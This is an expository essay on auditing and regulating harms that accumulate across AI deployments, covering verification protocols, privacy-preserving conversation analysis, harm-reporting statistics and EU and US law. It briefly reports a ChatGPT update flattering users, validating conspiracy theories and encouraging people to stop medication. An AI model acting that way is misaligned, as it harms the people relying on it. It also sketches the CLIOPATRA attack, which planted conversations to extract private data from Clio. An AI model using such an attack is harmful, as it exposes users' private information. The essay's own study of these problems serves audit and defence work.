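How much the companies have to share depends on the harm. A regulator can find the lending model's half-point gap by pooling only four totals from each of the 200 lenders: how many men and women applied, and how many of each the model refused. The lenders don't have to share individual applications. But totals can't show that ten employers rejected the same applicants, or that 20 companies' separate disclosures about Bea together give a picture of her life. Detecting either harm requires matching records about the same person across companies.

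### Checking a claim with an untrusted company's help

A regulator who collects totals also has to know whether they are true, and interactive proofs are one way to check. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who assumes that the prover may be lying. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, credit Chiesa and Gur with first applying the idea to distributions in 2018. Here the prover is a company that knows the whole distribution of its model's outputs, and the verifier is an auditor who has only a sample.

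Suppose a news assistant can cite any of a million websites, and its maker claims that the citations are widely spread. An auditor could check how many sites ever receive a citation (the support size) or the entropy, which is higher when the citations are more even. With N possible sites, an auditor working alone needs nearly N samples to estimate either figure, which here means close to a million citations. With the company's help, she can verify its figure with roughly √N samples, or about 1,000.

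The company helps by supplying information that the auditor can test but couldn't easily discover. In one protocol, it reports the share of citations that each sampled site receives, and the auditor checks these shares against the repeats in her sample. A sample of 1,000 citations would probably contain no repeats if all million sites were equally likely, but about 50 repeats if the citations were spread evenly over only 10,000 sites. For N sites, this protocol needs about N^(2/3) samples, or 10,000 for a million sites, because the auditor sends the company only random numbers. The protocols that need 1,000 samples let her send messages based on her sample.

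For some claims, the company's help gives the auditor no advantage. Suppose the company claims that its assistant cites each of a million sites equally often. The auditor already knows what that distribution looks like, so she can work out every reply an honest company would give. Any protocol that works with the company's help therefore also works without it, and testing for uniformity takes on the order of √N samples either way, where N is the number of sites.

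Proving that a distribution is far from uniform can be much easier, and in some settings the number of samples doesn't grow with N. A similar method can show that two distributions differ. Suppose a company has to prove that its chatbot answers children differently from adults. The auditor secretly flips a coin to decide whether to draw a reply to a child or to an adult, then shows the company the reply and asks which group it came from. The company must not be able to look the reply up in its logs. If the chatbot treats both groups alike, the company can only guess. If the total variation distance between the two kinds of reply is 0.5, the company can be right 75% of the time, and 40 rounds will usually settle the question. At a distance of 0.01, it can be right only 50.5% of the time, and the auditor needs about 78,500 rounds. The company's help can therefore avoid the extra samples that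 a huge number of possible outputs would otherwise require, but a small effect still takes many rounds to detect.

The auditor's sample may itself be sensitive, for example if users gave her their conversations. Du and colleagues ask why an auditor who doesn't trust the company's claims should trust it with her data. Her messages and her final verdict can both reveal something about the sample, so Du and colleagues require both to satisfy differential privacy, which limits what an output can reveal about one record. Their protocol for figures such as entropy needs about (N/ε)^(2/3) samples, where N is the number of sites and a smaller ε means stricter privacy. For a million sites, that is 10,000 samples when ε is 1 and about 46,000 when it is 0.1. When ε is 0.001, it is a million, and the company's help no longer reduces the number of samples she needs.

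Privacy is less demanding when the company claims that certain characteristics are independent of each other. The company states how common each value of each characteristic is. The auditor multiplies these shares to get the expected frequency of every combination, and compares the result with her sample. If the characteristics are related, the expected frequencies won't match the true ones, whatever shares the company states. The benefits office could use this test to try to show that wrong answers are unrelated to any combination of 20 yes-or-no facts about the person asking, and nobody would have to name a neglected subgroup in advance. But the test needs on the order of √N/σ² samples, where N is the number of possible combinations and σ is the smallest distance from independence it must detect. If the error rate is 7% for half the users and 4% for the rest, the distance is only 0.015,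 and detecting it would take about six million graded answers, ignoring constant factors. Comparing the two groups directly would take about 1,800, but the auditor would have to choose them in advance.

Claims about a finished log are easier to check. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (Aaronson, Gur and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with a company's help, an auditor can verify a wide class of claims about a record of n entries by reading on the order of √n of them. Suppose a lender has decided loan applications from 5 million men and 5 million women. It claims that the two refusal rates are within 0.1 percentage points of each other, but the real gap is 0.5. At least 20,000 entries, or 0.2% of the log, would have to change to make the claim true. The auditor could expect to catch the false claim by reading several thousand entries instead of all 10 million. If every lender proved its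 totals this way, a regulator could add them up without holding the logs.

In all these proofs, the auditor must draw the samples herself or choose which entries to read, and Aaronson and colleagues also assume that the company doesn't know which ones she reads. If the maker of the news assistant picked the 1,000 citations, it could pick citations to 1,000 different sites and pass. Honest samples could come from network taps or from users who donate their conversations, though those users may not be typical.

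Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, criticise the approach of verifying AI companies' claims with cryptography and statistics. They argue that such schemes rest on unexamined assumptions that reduce complex governance questions to ones a computer can answer, and that this creates loopholes for dishonest developers. The news assistant's maker could exploit such a loophole by proving that the citations cover 500,000 sites when most of those sites reprint the same agency's stories. The proof would be correct, but the number of sites was only a stand-in for the range of views, which is what people were worried about. A regulator could ask for the number of independent publishers instead, but somebody would have to decide which publishers are independent, and no protocol can do that.

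### Summaries of conversations that nobody reads

Conversations are harder to pool than refusals because nobody knows in advance what to count. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes software that Anthropic built to find patterns in its users' conversations without staff reading them. A language model briefly describes each conversation, leaving out private details. The software groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes any that still contain private information.

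Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. When they audited a run on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio has also helped Anthropic find abuse that no single transcript showed. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the cluster led staff to a coordinated operation, and they removed the accounts. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Outsiders get the version with the minimum sizes, which is worse at finding small patterns. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't prove that a pattern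 is absent.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that let outside researchers ask the questions. The teams came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations through the software, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. The researchers were free to publish unflattering findings, but they saw only clusters and counts.

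Because nobody reads the conversations, mistakes are hard to catch. The teams first tried their questions on a public dataset, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories when applied to Claude's users. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a question about each user's attitude to running, where Claude might decide that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them, so a study that used such a question to measure harm would greatly overstate it.

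The privacy protections are also in dispute. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio by adding their own conversations to the data, and recovered an invented patient's medical history in up to 65% of test cases. Anthropic had considered this kind of attack and judged it possible but far too difficult for the reward, partly because the planted conversations would have to end up in a random sample of a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that wider access and published results give more people the means and the motive to try. They doubt that any protection without a formal guarantee will be enough.

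*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a differential privacy guarantee. The system adds noise when it groups conversations into clusters and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the summary using only the keywords with the highest noisy counts, so the summary can't reveal more about anyone than the noisy results do. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the three noisy steps. But the guarantee covers single conversations, so it is weaker for a user who has many. A summary built from keywords may also omit details that would show what went wrong.

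Both systems drop small clusters, which is a problem when combining their results. Suppose a harmful pattern affects ten users at each of 100 companies, and every company discards clusters of fewer than 50. All 100 reports will omit the pattern, although it affects 1,000 people. If each company instead publishes its count with enough noise for an ε of 0.1, the noise will have a standard deviation of about 14, so ten cases at one company will be hard to tell from none. But the errors partly cancel when a regulator adds the counts, and the total will be 1,000, give or take about 140.

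The regulator can add the counts only if every company counts the same thing. Each company's software would form its own clusters, so the regulator would have to give every company the same questions and answer options, and the companies' models might still answer differently. Both the results in Tamkin and colleagues' paper and the 2026 pilot also exclude Anthropic's business customers, so the published evidence can't show how Claude behaves inside a bank's chatbot or an employer's hiring tool.

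### Reports from the people affected

Some evidence can come directly from people who think a system has harmed them. They can submit reports to a public database, which can cover every company that uses the same model. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test that uses such reports to find groups that suffer more than their share of harm.

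For each group G, the test compares the group's share of the reports, μ_G, with its share of everyone the system affects, μ⁰_G. The null hypothesis is that the group is not overrepresented by more than a chosen factor β:

μ_G < β · μ⁰_G.

Reports arrive one at a time, and the database's administrator wants to stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Running an ordinary test after every report would produce too many false alarms. One version of Dai and colleagues' test avoids this by treating each report as a bet against the null hypothesis.

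Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, so the null hypothesis allows it up to 20% of the reports. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1. At the largest bet allowed, a report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.8, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group files exactly 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the bets make no profit on average. The chance that the stake will ever reach 290 is then at most one in 290, by Ville's inequality.

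The administrator flags a group when its stake reaches the number of groups divided by the accepted false alarm rate. For 29 groups and a rate of 10%, the threshold is 290. This keeps the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group below 10%, however many reports arrive. If the group in the example files half the reports, its stake will typically reach 290 after about 31 reports. The actual test adjusts the size of its bets as reports arrive.

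Dai and colleagues applied the test to American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. With 29 groups defined by age and sex and β set at 2, it would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Setting β at 3 would have delayed the flags to 5 April and 15 May. Later studies confirmed that the vaccines raised the risk most for young men. But Dai and colleagues ran the test in hindsight, on reports they had already filtered for myocarditis, so somebody would have had to suspect myocarditis before using the test this way in 2021.

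Their other case used 2019 mortgage applications to three large American lenders. Applicants were divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy level of debt relative to income. No reporting system existed, so they simulated three patterns of reporting. The table gives average results for the betting test. A relative risk of 1.7 means the first group flagged suffered this harm 70% more often than the average applicant.

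| Who reported | Reports needed at β = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports needed at β = 1.8 | Relative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone who was refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly refused applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

When most reports came from applicants with poor finances, whose refusals didn't count as harm, the alarm came sooner but usually picked out a less severely harmed group. The test guarantees only that a group is overrepresented among the reports. To infer harm, the administrator must assume a limit, b, on how much more readily the group reports each case of harm than people do on average. If the test finds overrepresentation by a factor of β, the group's true relative risk is at least β/b. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group suffers at least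 40% more harm than average. If b could be as high as 2, the same result doesn't show any extra harm.

Underreporting can hide a harm completely. If a group suffers twice the average harm but is half as likely to report each case, it will file an average number of reports, and the test won't detect the harm. The benefits office's second-language writers could easily be such a group. The administrator can't determine b from the reports alone and needs other evidence about who complains.

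*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version of this idea, in which people affected by a particular system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. The paper contrasts two American databases. The consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints as a whole. The vaccine database is designed to find unusual numbers of similar reports, and it has led to the discovery of several side effects.

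Informal reporting has sometimes worked for AI. In April 2025, users complained online that a ChatGPT update was validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week after release. But this problem affected many kinds of users, and posts about it were popular. A fault that affected only a small group might never have attracted attention.

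A company that collects reports about its own product can fix a fault quickly, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside body could collect reports about an algorithm that several banks use, but it couldn't change the algorithm directly. Dai and colleagues note that many such bodies depend on grants and don't last.

In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues for listening to users because outside audits can miss harms that only the user can recognise. A chatbot that adapts to each person may behave differently after months of conversation than it does in an auditor's fresh account. Two people from the same demographic group can also take the same reply differently. Someone may at first welcome food suggestions based on their culture and later find them reductive. An auditor who compared average outcomes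 between groups would miss all of these differences.

Cha's argument covers only harms that people notice and feel bad about. A woman whom the lending model rejects cannot know that it would have accepted a man, and someone who believes a chatbot's false claim has no reason to report it. Reporting also takes time and may mean disclosing private information, and Cha warns that these burdens would fall most heavily on minorities.

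### Who can see inside more than one company

Reports from users don't show how many conversations led to no complaint, and an auditor needs that number to calculate a rate. The companies hold it, and the copyright litigation against OpenAI shows how hard it can be to obtain. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted to search them for copies of their articles. OpenAI objected that the order undermined its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the case.

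OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the two sides then fought over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered it to hand over all 20 million, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The judges accepted that conversations without copied text could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

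The same is true of any harm that has to be measured as a rate, because an investigator who receives only the incriminating conversations can't tell how common they are. But the order applied to one lawsuit and gave the publishers records only from OpenAI, not from its competitors.

Evaluators who work inside the companies may be better placed to pool evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

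METR has access to both companies, so it could run the same test at each, for example by comparing error rates for native speakers and second-language writers. If both companies let it keep the totals, it could add them up. Matching one person's ChatGPT history with their Claude history would be much harder to arrange, because both companies would have to agree to release confidential data. METR would then hold the kind of linked file that makes pooling dangerous. It also wouldn't get the loan records from the two developers, because the lenders hold those.

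## Whether regulators and courts can act on statistical evidence

In Europe, the lenders will at least have to keep those records. The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses creditworthiness or screens job applicants as high-risk. It puts duties on providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, which use it. In the lending example, the model's maker is the provider and the 200 lenders are deployers. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed several duties relevant to accumulating harms.

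### What companies must record and monitor

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A lender's logs might therefore comply without showing which applicants were women. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors also miss failures in how people work with a system, such as when staff stop carrying out the oversight they are responsible for.

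Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must keep them longer if the system's purpose calls for it, but data protection law may require a shorter period. The AI Office, which enforces the Act for some systems, can impose fines up to five years after an infringement ends, and by then a company may have lawfully deleted the logs that would have proved the infringement.

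An unaltered log may still cover less than it seems to. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a survey of 3,413 public web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the software's size limit. The fingerprints of those readings were genuine but covered only the beginning of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that each important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out. A regulator could then tell whether a lender's log of "all decisions" includes the ones staff made by telephone.

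Article 72 comes closest to requiring providers to look for accumulating harms. They must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The lending model's maker is well placed to add up the totals from all 200 lenders and find the half-point gap. But the article mentions only data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 treats banks as having met their own monitoring duty if they follow the governance rules in financial services law, so the maker may have to negotiate for the totals. Recital 155, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that monitoring should cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. That could include two screening tools that are each fair alone but produce unfair results when an employer uses both.

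Comparing ethnic groups is harder, because European data protection law restricts the use of data about ethnic origin. The amended Act lets providers and deployers use such data to detect bias when strictly necessary and when other data would not be enough. They must not pass the data to anyone else and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Each lender could calculate its own totals, but the lenders couldn't use this permission to pool applicants' individual records.

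Article 26 also requires a deployer to inform the provider and the authorities, and suspend use of a system, if it has reason to think that normal use may put people's health, safety or rights at risk. This duty applies even if no incident has occurred. A sound statistical finding could be reason enough, but a lender whose model refused 50 men and 53 women has no such finding.

| Duty | Who must act | Applies from | Would an accumulating harm trigger it? |
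| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build in automatic logs (Article 12) | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 | It needs no trigger, but the log may omit the facts that matter |
| Keep logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 | It needs no trigger, but six months may be too short |
| Monitor use and suspend it if necessary (Article 26) | Deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, but one deployment may have too little data to raise suspicion |
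| Monitor performance (Article 72) | Provider | August 2026 | It needs no trigger, and it could reveal the harm if deployers share data |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | August 2026 | Only if the provider discovers the harm and it is serious enough |

The December 2027 date covers uses such as lending and hiring, and the August 2028 date covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 kept their original date, but they have little to apply to before December 2027 because they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until then. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

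These duties may not apply to the benefits office's chatbot at all. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess who is eligible for benefits, but probably not chatbots that only answer questions about benefits.

### When an accumulating harm counts as an incident

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of people's rights across several countries.

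Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can qualify even if nobody is physically hurt. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), providers should report only breaches that significantly interfere with these rights "on a large scale". Providers can't judge scale without counting, so this threshold favours statistical evidence in one respect. But the draft's examples are severe, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. It is unclear whether a provider would have to report 500 extra refusals among 100,000 women.

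The draft's test of causation is whether the harm would have occurred, or would probably have occurred, without the malfunction. At the lenders, the excess of 500 refusals easily passes this test if the men and women were equally qualified. Any one woman's refusal would have trouble passing, because a fair model would probably have refused her too. The draft doesn't specify whether the provider should consider the excess or the individual refusal.

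Gradual harms can also go unreported because each step is too small to count as an incident. The draft gives "significant drops in accuracy" as an example of an incident, but a system that loses half a point of accuracy in each of ten updates may never have a significant drop. And because the reporting deadline starts only when the provider becomes aware of an incident, a provider that never compares refusal rates never has to meet it. That provider would be neglecting its monitoring duty under Article 72, however, and a regulator could prove that neglect more easily than the disparity itself.

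The EU AI Act has a separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models, and even dramatic events may fall outside the reporting rules. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, but that companies might not have to report future incidents.

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, sets a much higher threshold. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single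 incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or a model's escape from human control. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 unrelated conversations, those deaths would not meet the definition, because no single incident caused them.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, even if no incident has occurred. These include risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights. The companies must then reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. These duties cover harms like a slow shift in what millions of people read. The amended AI Act makes the same assessments and audits the starting point for judging AI systems built into the largest platforms.

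The Digital Services Act also gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from platforms to study systemic risks. This right could provide the evidence that outside researchers lack, but it applies only to very large services, so it wouldn't cover the lenders or the benefits office. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. According to the amendment's preamble, regulators may use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

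### Discrimination that statistics alone can prove

American employment law has accepted statistical proof of harm since 1971, when the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power*. In a disparate-impact claim, workers must identify a hiring practice and show that it disadvantages a protected group, but they don't have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate. For race and sex, the employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it, and the workers can still win by identifying an equally useful alternative that does less harm.

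In 1978, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for such cases. It treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Courts also consider how many standard deviations (the typical size of a chance difference) separate the actual result from the result expected under equal treatment. In 1977, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations is unlikely to be due to chance.

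| Applicants | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate divided by men's | Gap in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 men, 10 women | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 100 men, 100 women | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 men, 100,000 women | 90% | 89.5% | 0.99 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 men, 100,000 women | 2% | 1.5% | 0.75 | 8.5 |

The employer with ten applicants of each sex fails the four-fifths rule, although its result could easily be due to chance. The employers in the last two rows have the same half-point gap, but only the more selective one fails. If the lending model screened job applicants and passed 90% of the men, it could reject up to 28% of the women and still satisfy the rule.

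Passing the four-fifths rule doesn't always protect an employer. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about 1.3% of Black police officers and cadets had failed a drug test over eight years, compared with 0.3% of white ones. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.99. A federal appeals court held that the statistically significant difference was enough to establish disparate impact, without proof that it was also large. Other courts have given more weight to the size of the gap. A claim based on a difference of half a percentage point is possible, but claimants need records of tens of thousands of decisions and may need a court that doesn't require a large gap.

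*Mobley v. Workday* could allow claimants to pool decisions from many employers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software without success. He alleged that its screening tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. By suing the software company instead of each employer, he avoids proving a disparity separately in each employer's small set of applicants. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period concerned.

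Lin's approval let the applicants proceed together but didn't decide whether the software discriminates. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) described the case as ongoing.

The requirement to identify a practice is hard to meet when tools that are each fair produce an unfair result together. The employer whose two screening tools are each fair, for example, shortlists women at half the rate for men, far below the four-fifths threshold. Claimants who challenged either tool by itself would find no disparity. They would have to persuade the court that the practice is the rule requiring applicants to pass both, or that the tools can't be analysed separately.

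### A drug that raised a common risk

Drug regulators have dealt with harms that no single case can prove. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen had prevented heart attacks in the comparison group. The trial couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group.

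A later trial compared Vioxx with a placebo. Patients taking Vioxx had 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 3,059 patient-years, or 1.5 for every 100 patients each year. The placebo group had 26 in 3,327 patient-years, or about 0.8. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

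A doctor with 100 patients on Vioxx would have expected one or two of these events in a year, compared with slightly less than one without the drug. Many patients had other risk factors for a heart attack, such as age or smoking, so an individual's file could not show that Vioxx had caused it. Detecting the difference takes about 3,400 patients in each group, followed for a year, by the sample-size formula used for the lenders, and a large health insurer has that many patients while a single doctor does not.

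American courts disagreed about what the statistics proved for any one patient. In *Merck v. Garza* (2011), the Texas Supreme Court required more than one study showing that the drug at least doubled the risk. The reasoning is that if a drug doubles a risk, half the cases among its users are extra, so the drug is as likely as not to have caused any given case. As with the refused women, a count of extra cases can understate the share that the drug caused. In the placebo trial, the risk was 1.92 times as high for patients taking the drug, which makes 48% of their cases extra. On that reasoning, a company whose product raises a common risk by 90% could defeat every individual claim, even if the product caused thousands of heart attacks.

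Merck settled most of the American claims in 2007 for $4.85 billion, without admitting fault. To qualify, people had to document a heart attack or stroke and show that they had received at least 30 pills and had probably taken some in the two weeks before. They didn't have to prove that Vioxx had caused their illness. This meant that nobody had to identify the true victims, but some of the money went to people who would have fallen ill anyway.

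In 2007 Congress also ordered the FDA to build a system for monitoring drugs already on sale. Until then the agency had relied heavily on reports from doctors, patients and companies. These help identify rare and unusual reactions but often miss an increase in heart attacks, because doctors seldom suspect a drug when an older patient has one. The new system, Sentinel, uses the records of insurers and health care organisations. Each organisation holds its records in a common format, runs the same program on them when the FDA has a question, and sends back mostly totals. The FDA can therefore compare rates across tens of millions of people without holding their records.

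Sentinel can also correct a false impression. After the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding among users of dabigatran, a new blood thinner, it used Sentinel's pilot version in 2012 to compare bleeding rates. The rate was 1.8 to 2.6 times as high among new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors had probably reported more cases with dabigatran because it was new. This comparison was useful but incomplete, even though the records were good. A larger FDA study in 2014, which adjusted for differences between the patients, found that dabigatran caused more bleeding in the stomach and intestines than warfarin but fewer strokes and deaths.

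An AI version of Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring drug safety, would be easiest to build for lending and hiring, where companies already record each decision. It would be much harder to build for chatbots. Insurers record prescriptions and heart attacks under standard codes because they pay for the drugs and the treatment, but nobody keeps a record that links a chatbot's wrong answer about a benefit to a person's failure to claim it.

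### When the defendant holds the proof

A court's willingness to accept statistics is of little use to claimants who can't get the data. Cen and colleagues studied how people fail to obtain evidence about AI and other automated systems before trial. Claimants usually have to explain why the evidence is necessary, but they often can't say what it would show until they have access to it. Cen and colleagues call the result the privatisation of proof, because the company controls the evidence and can demand that justification.

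Their clearest data concern TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples in criminal cases. Courts refused to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the two sides disputed access. In one refusal, a California court reasoned that the defence could judge the program from published descriptions and validation studies. A New Jersey court reached the opposite conclusion in *State v. Pickett* (2021), noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies offered to support it.

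The defence in *Pickett* could cite an earlier case in which experts had examined the source code of a similar program called FST. They found that it left out some genetic data, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty, and that its documentation didn't reveal this. The experts could examine the code only because another court had ordered its release. Most claimants have no such precedent to cite.

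These figures come from one product and from criminal trials, so they don't show how often civil claimants fail. Someone trying to prove an accumulating harm also needs different evidence, because the lending model's half-point gap would show up in its decision logs but not in its source code. Claimants can sometimes get logs, as they did in the dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, but those claimants were large publishers with the money for a long dispute.

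A person's own record is a poor substitute for statistical evidence. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court found that a defendant could adequately challenge his COMPAS score by checking the answers used to calculate it and the resulting score. Cen and colleagues object that one person's inputs and outputs can't show whether a result reflects that person or the way the system treats a whole group.

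Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A claimant who can't inspect a lending model might learn enough by sending it thousands of paired applications, if they have permission to query it and enough computing power. This kind of testing protects the company's secrets, but it works only while the model still exists, and an update can make the test useless for past decisions. Cen and colleagues propose that judges start with what the legal claim requires, then consider whether a request is proportionate and whether there is a reasonable alternative. A disparate-impact claim requires rates for each group, so under this approach a claimant should at least get each group's totals.

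### Harms that nobody can sue over

Better access to evidence helps only if someone brings a case. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argued in *Beyond the Individual* (2021) that private claims can't deal with societal harm, meaning damage to an interest that everyone shares, such as fair elections or the rule of law. People may not know that a system has affected them. Their own loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit or to count in court. They may also not want to complain, because the system benefits them or they care less about the damage to society. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery, for example, is unlikely to sue over its effect on public debate.

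Smuha compares harms that accumulate across AI deployments to pollution. A factory may harm a river without injuring anyone enough to sue, so environmental law relies on public monitoring, impact assessments and rights that don't depend on personal injury. She proposes similar tools for AI, including independent public monitoring of its effects on society and a right to sue without proving individual harm. The AI Act partly does this by letting anyone with grounds to think a company has broken it complain to a regulator, whether or not the breach affected them.

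A government can stop public enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Workers can still sue under the statutes, as the Workday applicants are doing, but they have to find and pay for the evidence themselves. Smuha's argument is strongest for harms that no private claimant could take to court. A change of government is also most damaging for these harms, because nobody could step in if the regulator withdrew. The argument therefore supports giving citizens a right to sue alongside public enforcement.

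### Pausing a system and punishing its maker

Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 deployments, 20 of which are harmful, using a statistical test that catches 80% of harmful deployments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The test would flag 16 harmful deployments and 49 harmless ones. If the regulator fined everyone it flagged, about three-quarters of those fined would be innocent.

Licensing is one way to act on statistical evidence without treating it as proof of guilt. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with surgeons. Hospitals let surgeons operate without knowing how their minds work, because surgeons qualify for a defined role, others monitor their results, and an authority can withdraw permission. The paper proposes authorising AI in sensitive fields on similar terms. Before deployment, the company would have to set the thresholds for restricting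 or withdrawing the system, name the person who decides, and state how quickly that person must act. A deployment without a revocation plan, monitoring or a route of appeal would not get permission, however well the system performed in tests.

The case for acting on weaker evidence rests on the cost of a mistake. If p is the probability that a deployment is harmful, C is the cost of pausing a harmless one and H is the cost of leaving a harmful one running, then a pause is worthwhile when

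p > C / (C + H).

In the example, each of the 65 flagged deployments has about a 25% chance of being harmful. If leaving a harmful system running is four times as bad as pausing a harmless one, the regulator should pause any deployment with more than a 20% chance of being harmful, which includes all 65. If punishing an innocent company is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, a fine requires a probability above 91%. A second test on fresh data would still flag about 13 harmful deployments and two or three harmless ones, so each would have about an 84% chance of being harmful. Any that a third test also flagged would have about a 99% chance, which is high enough for a fine.

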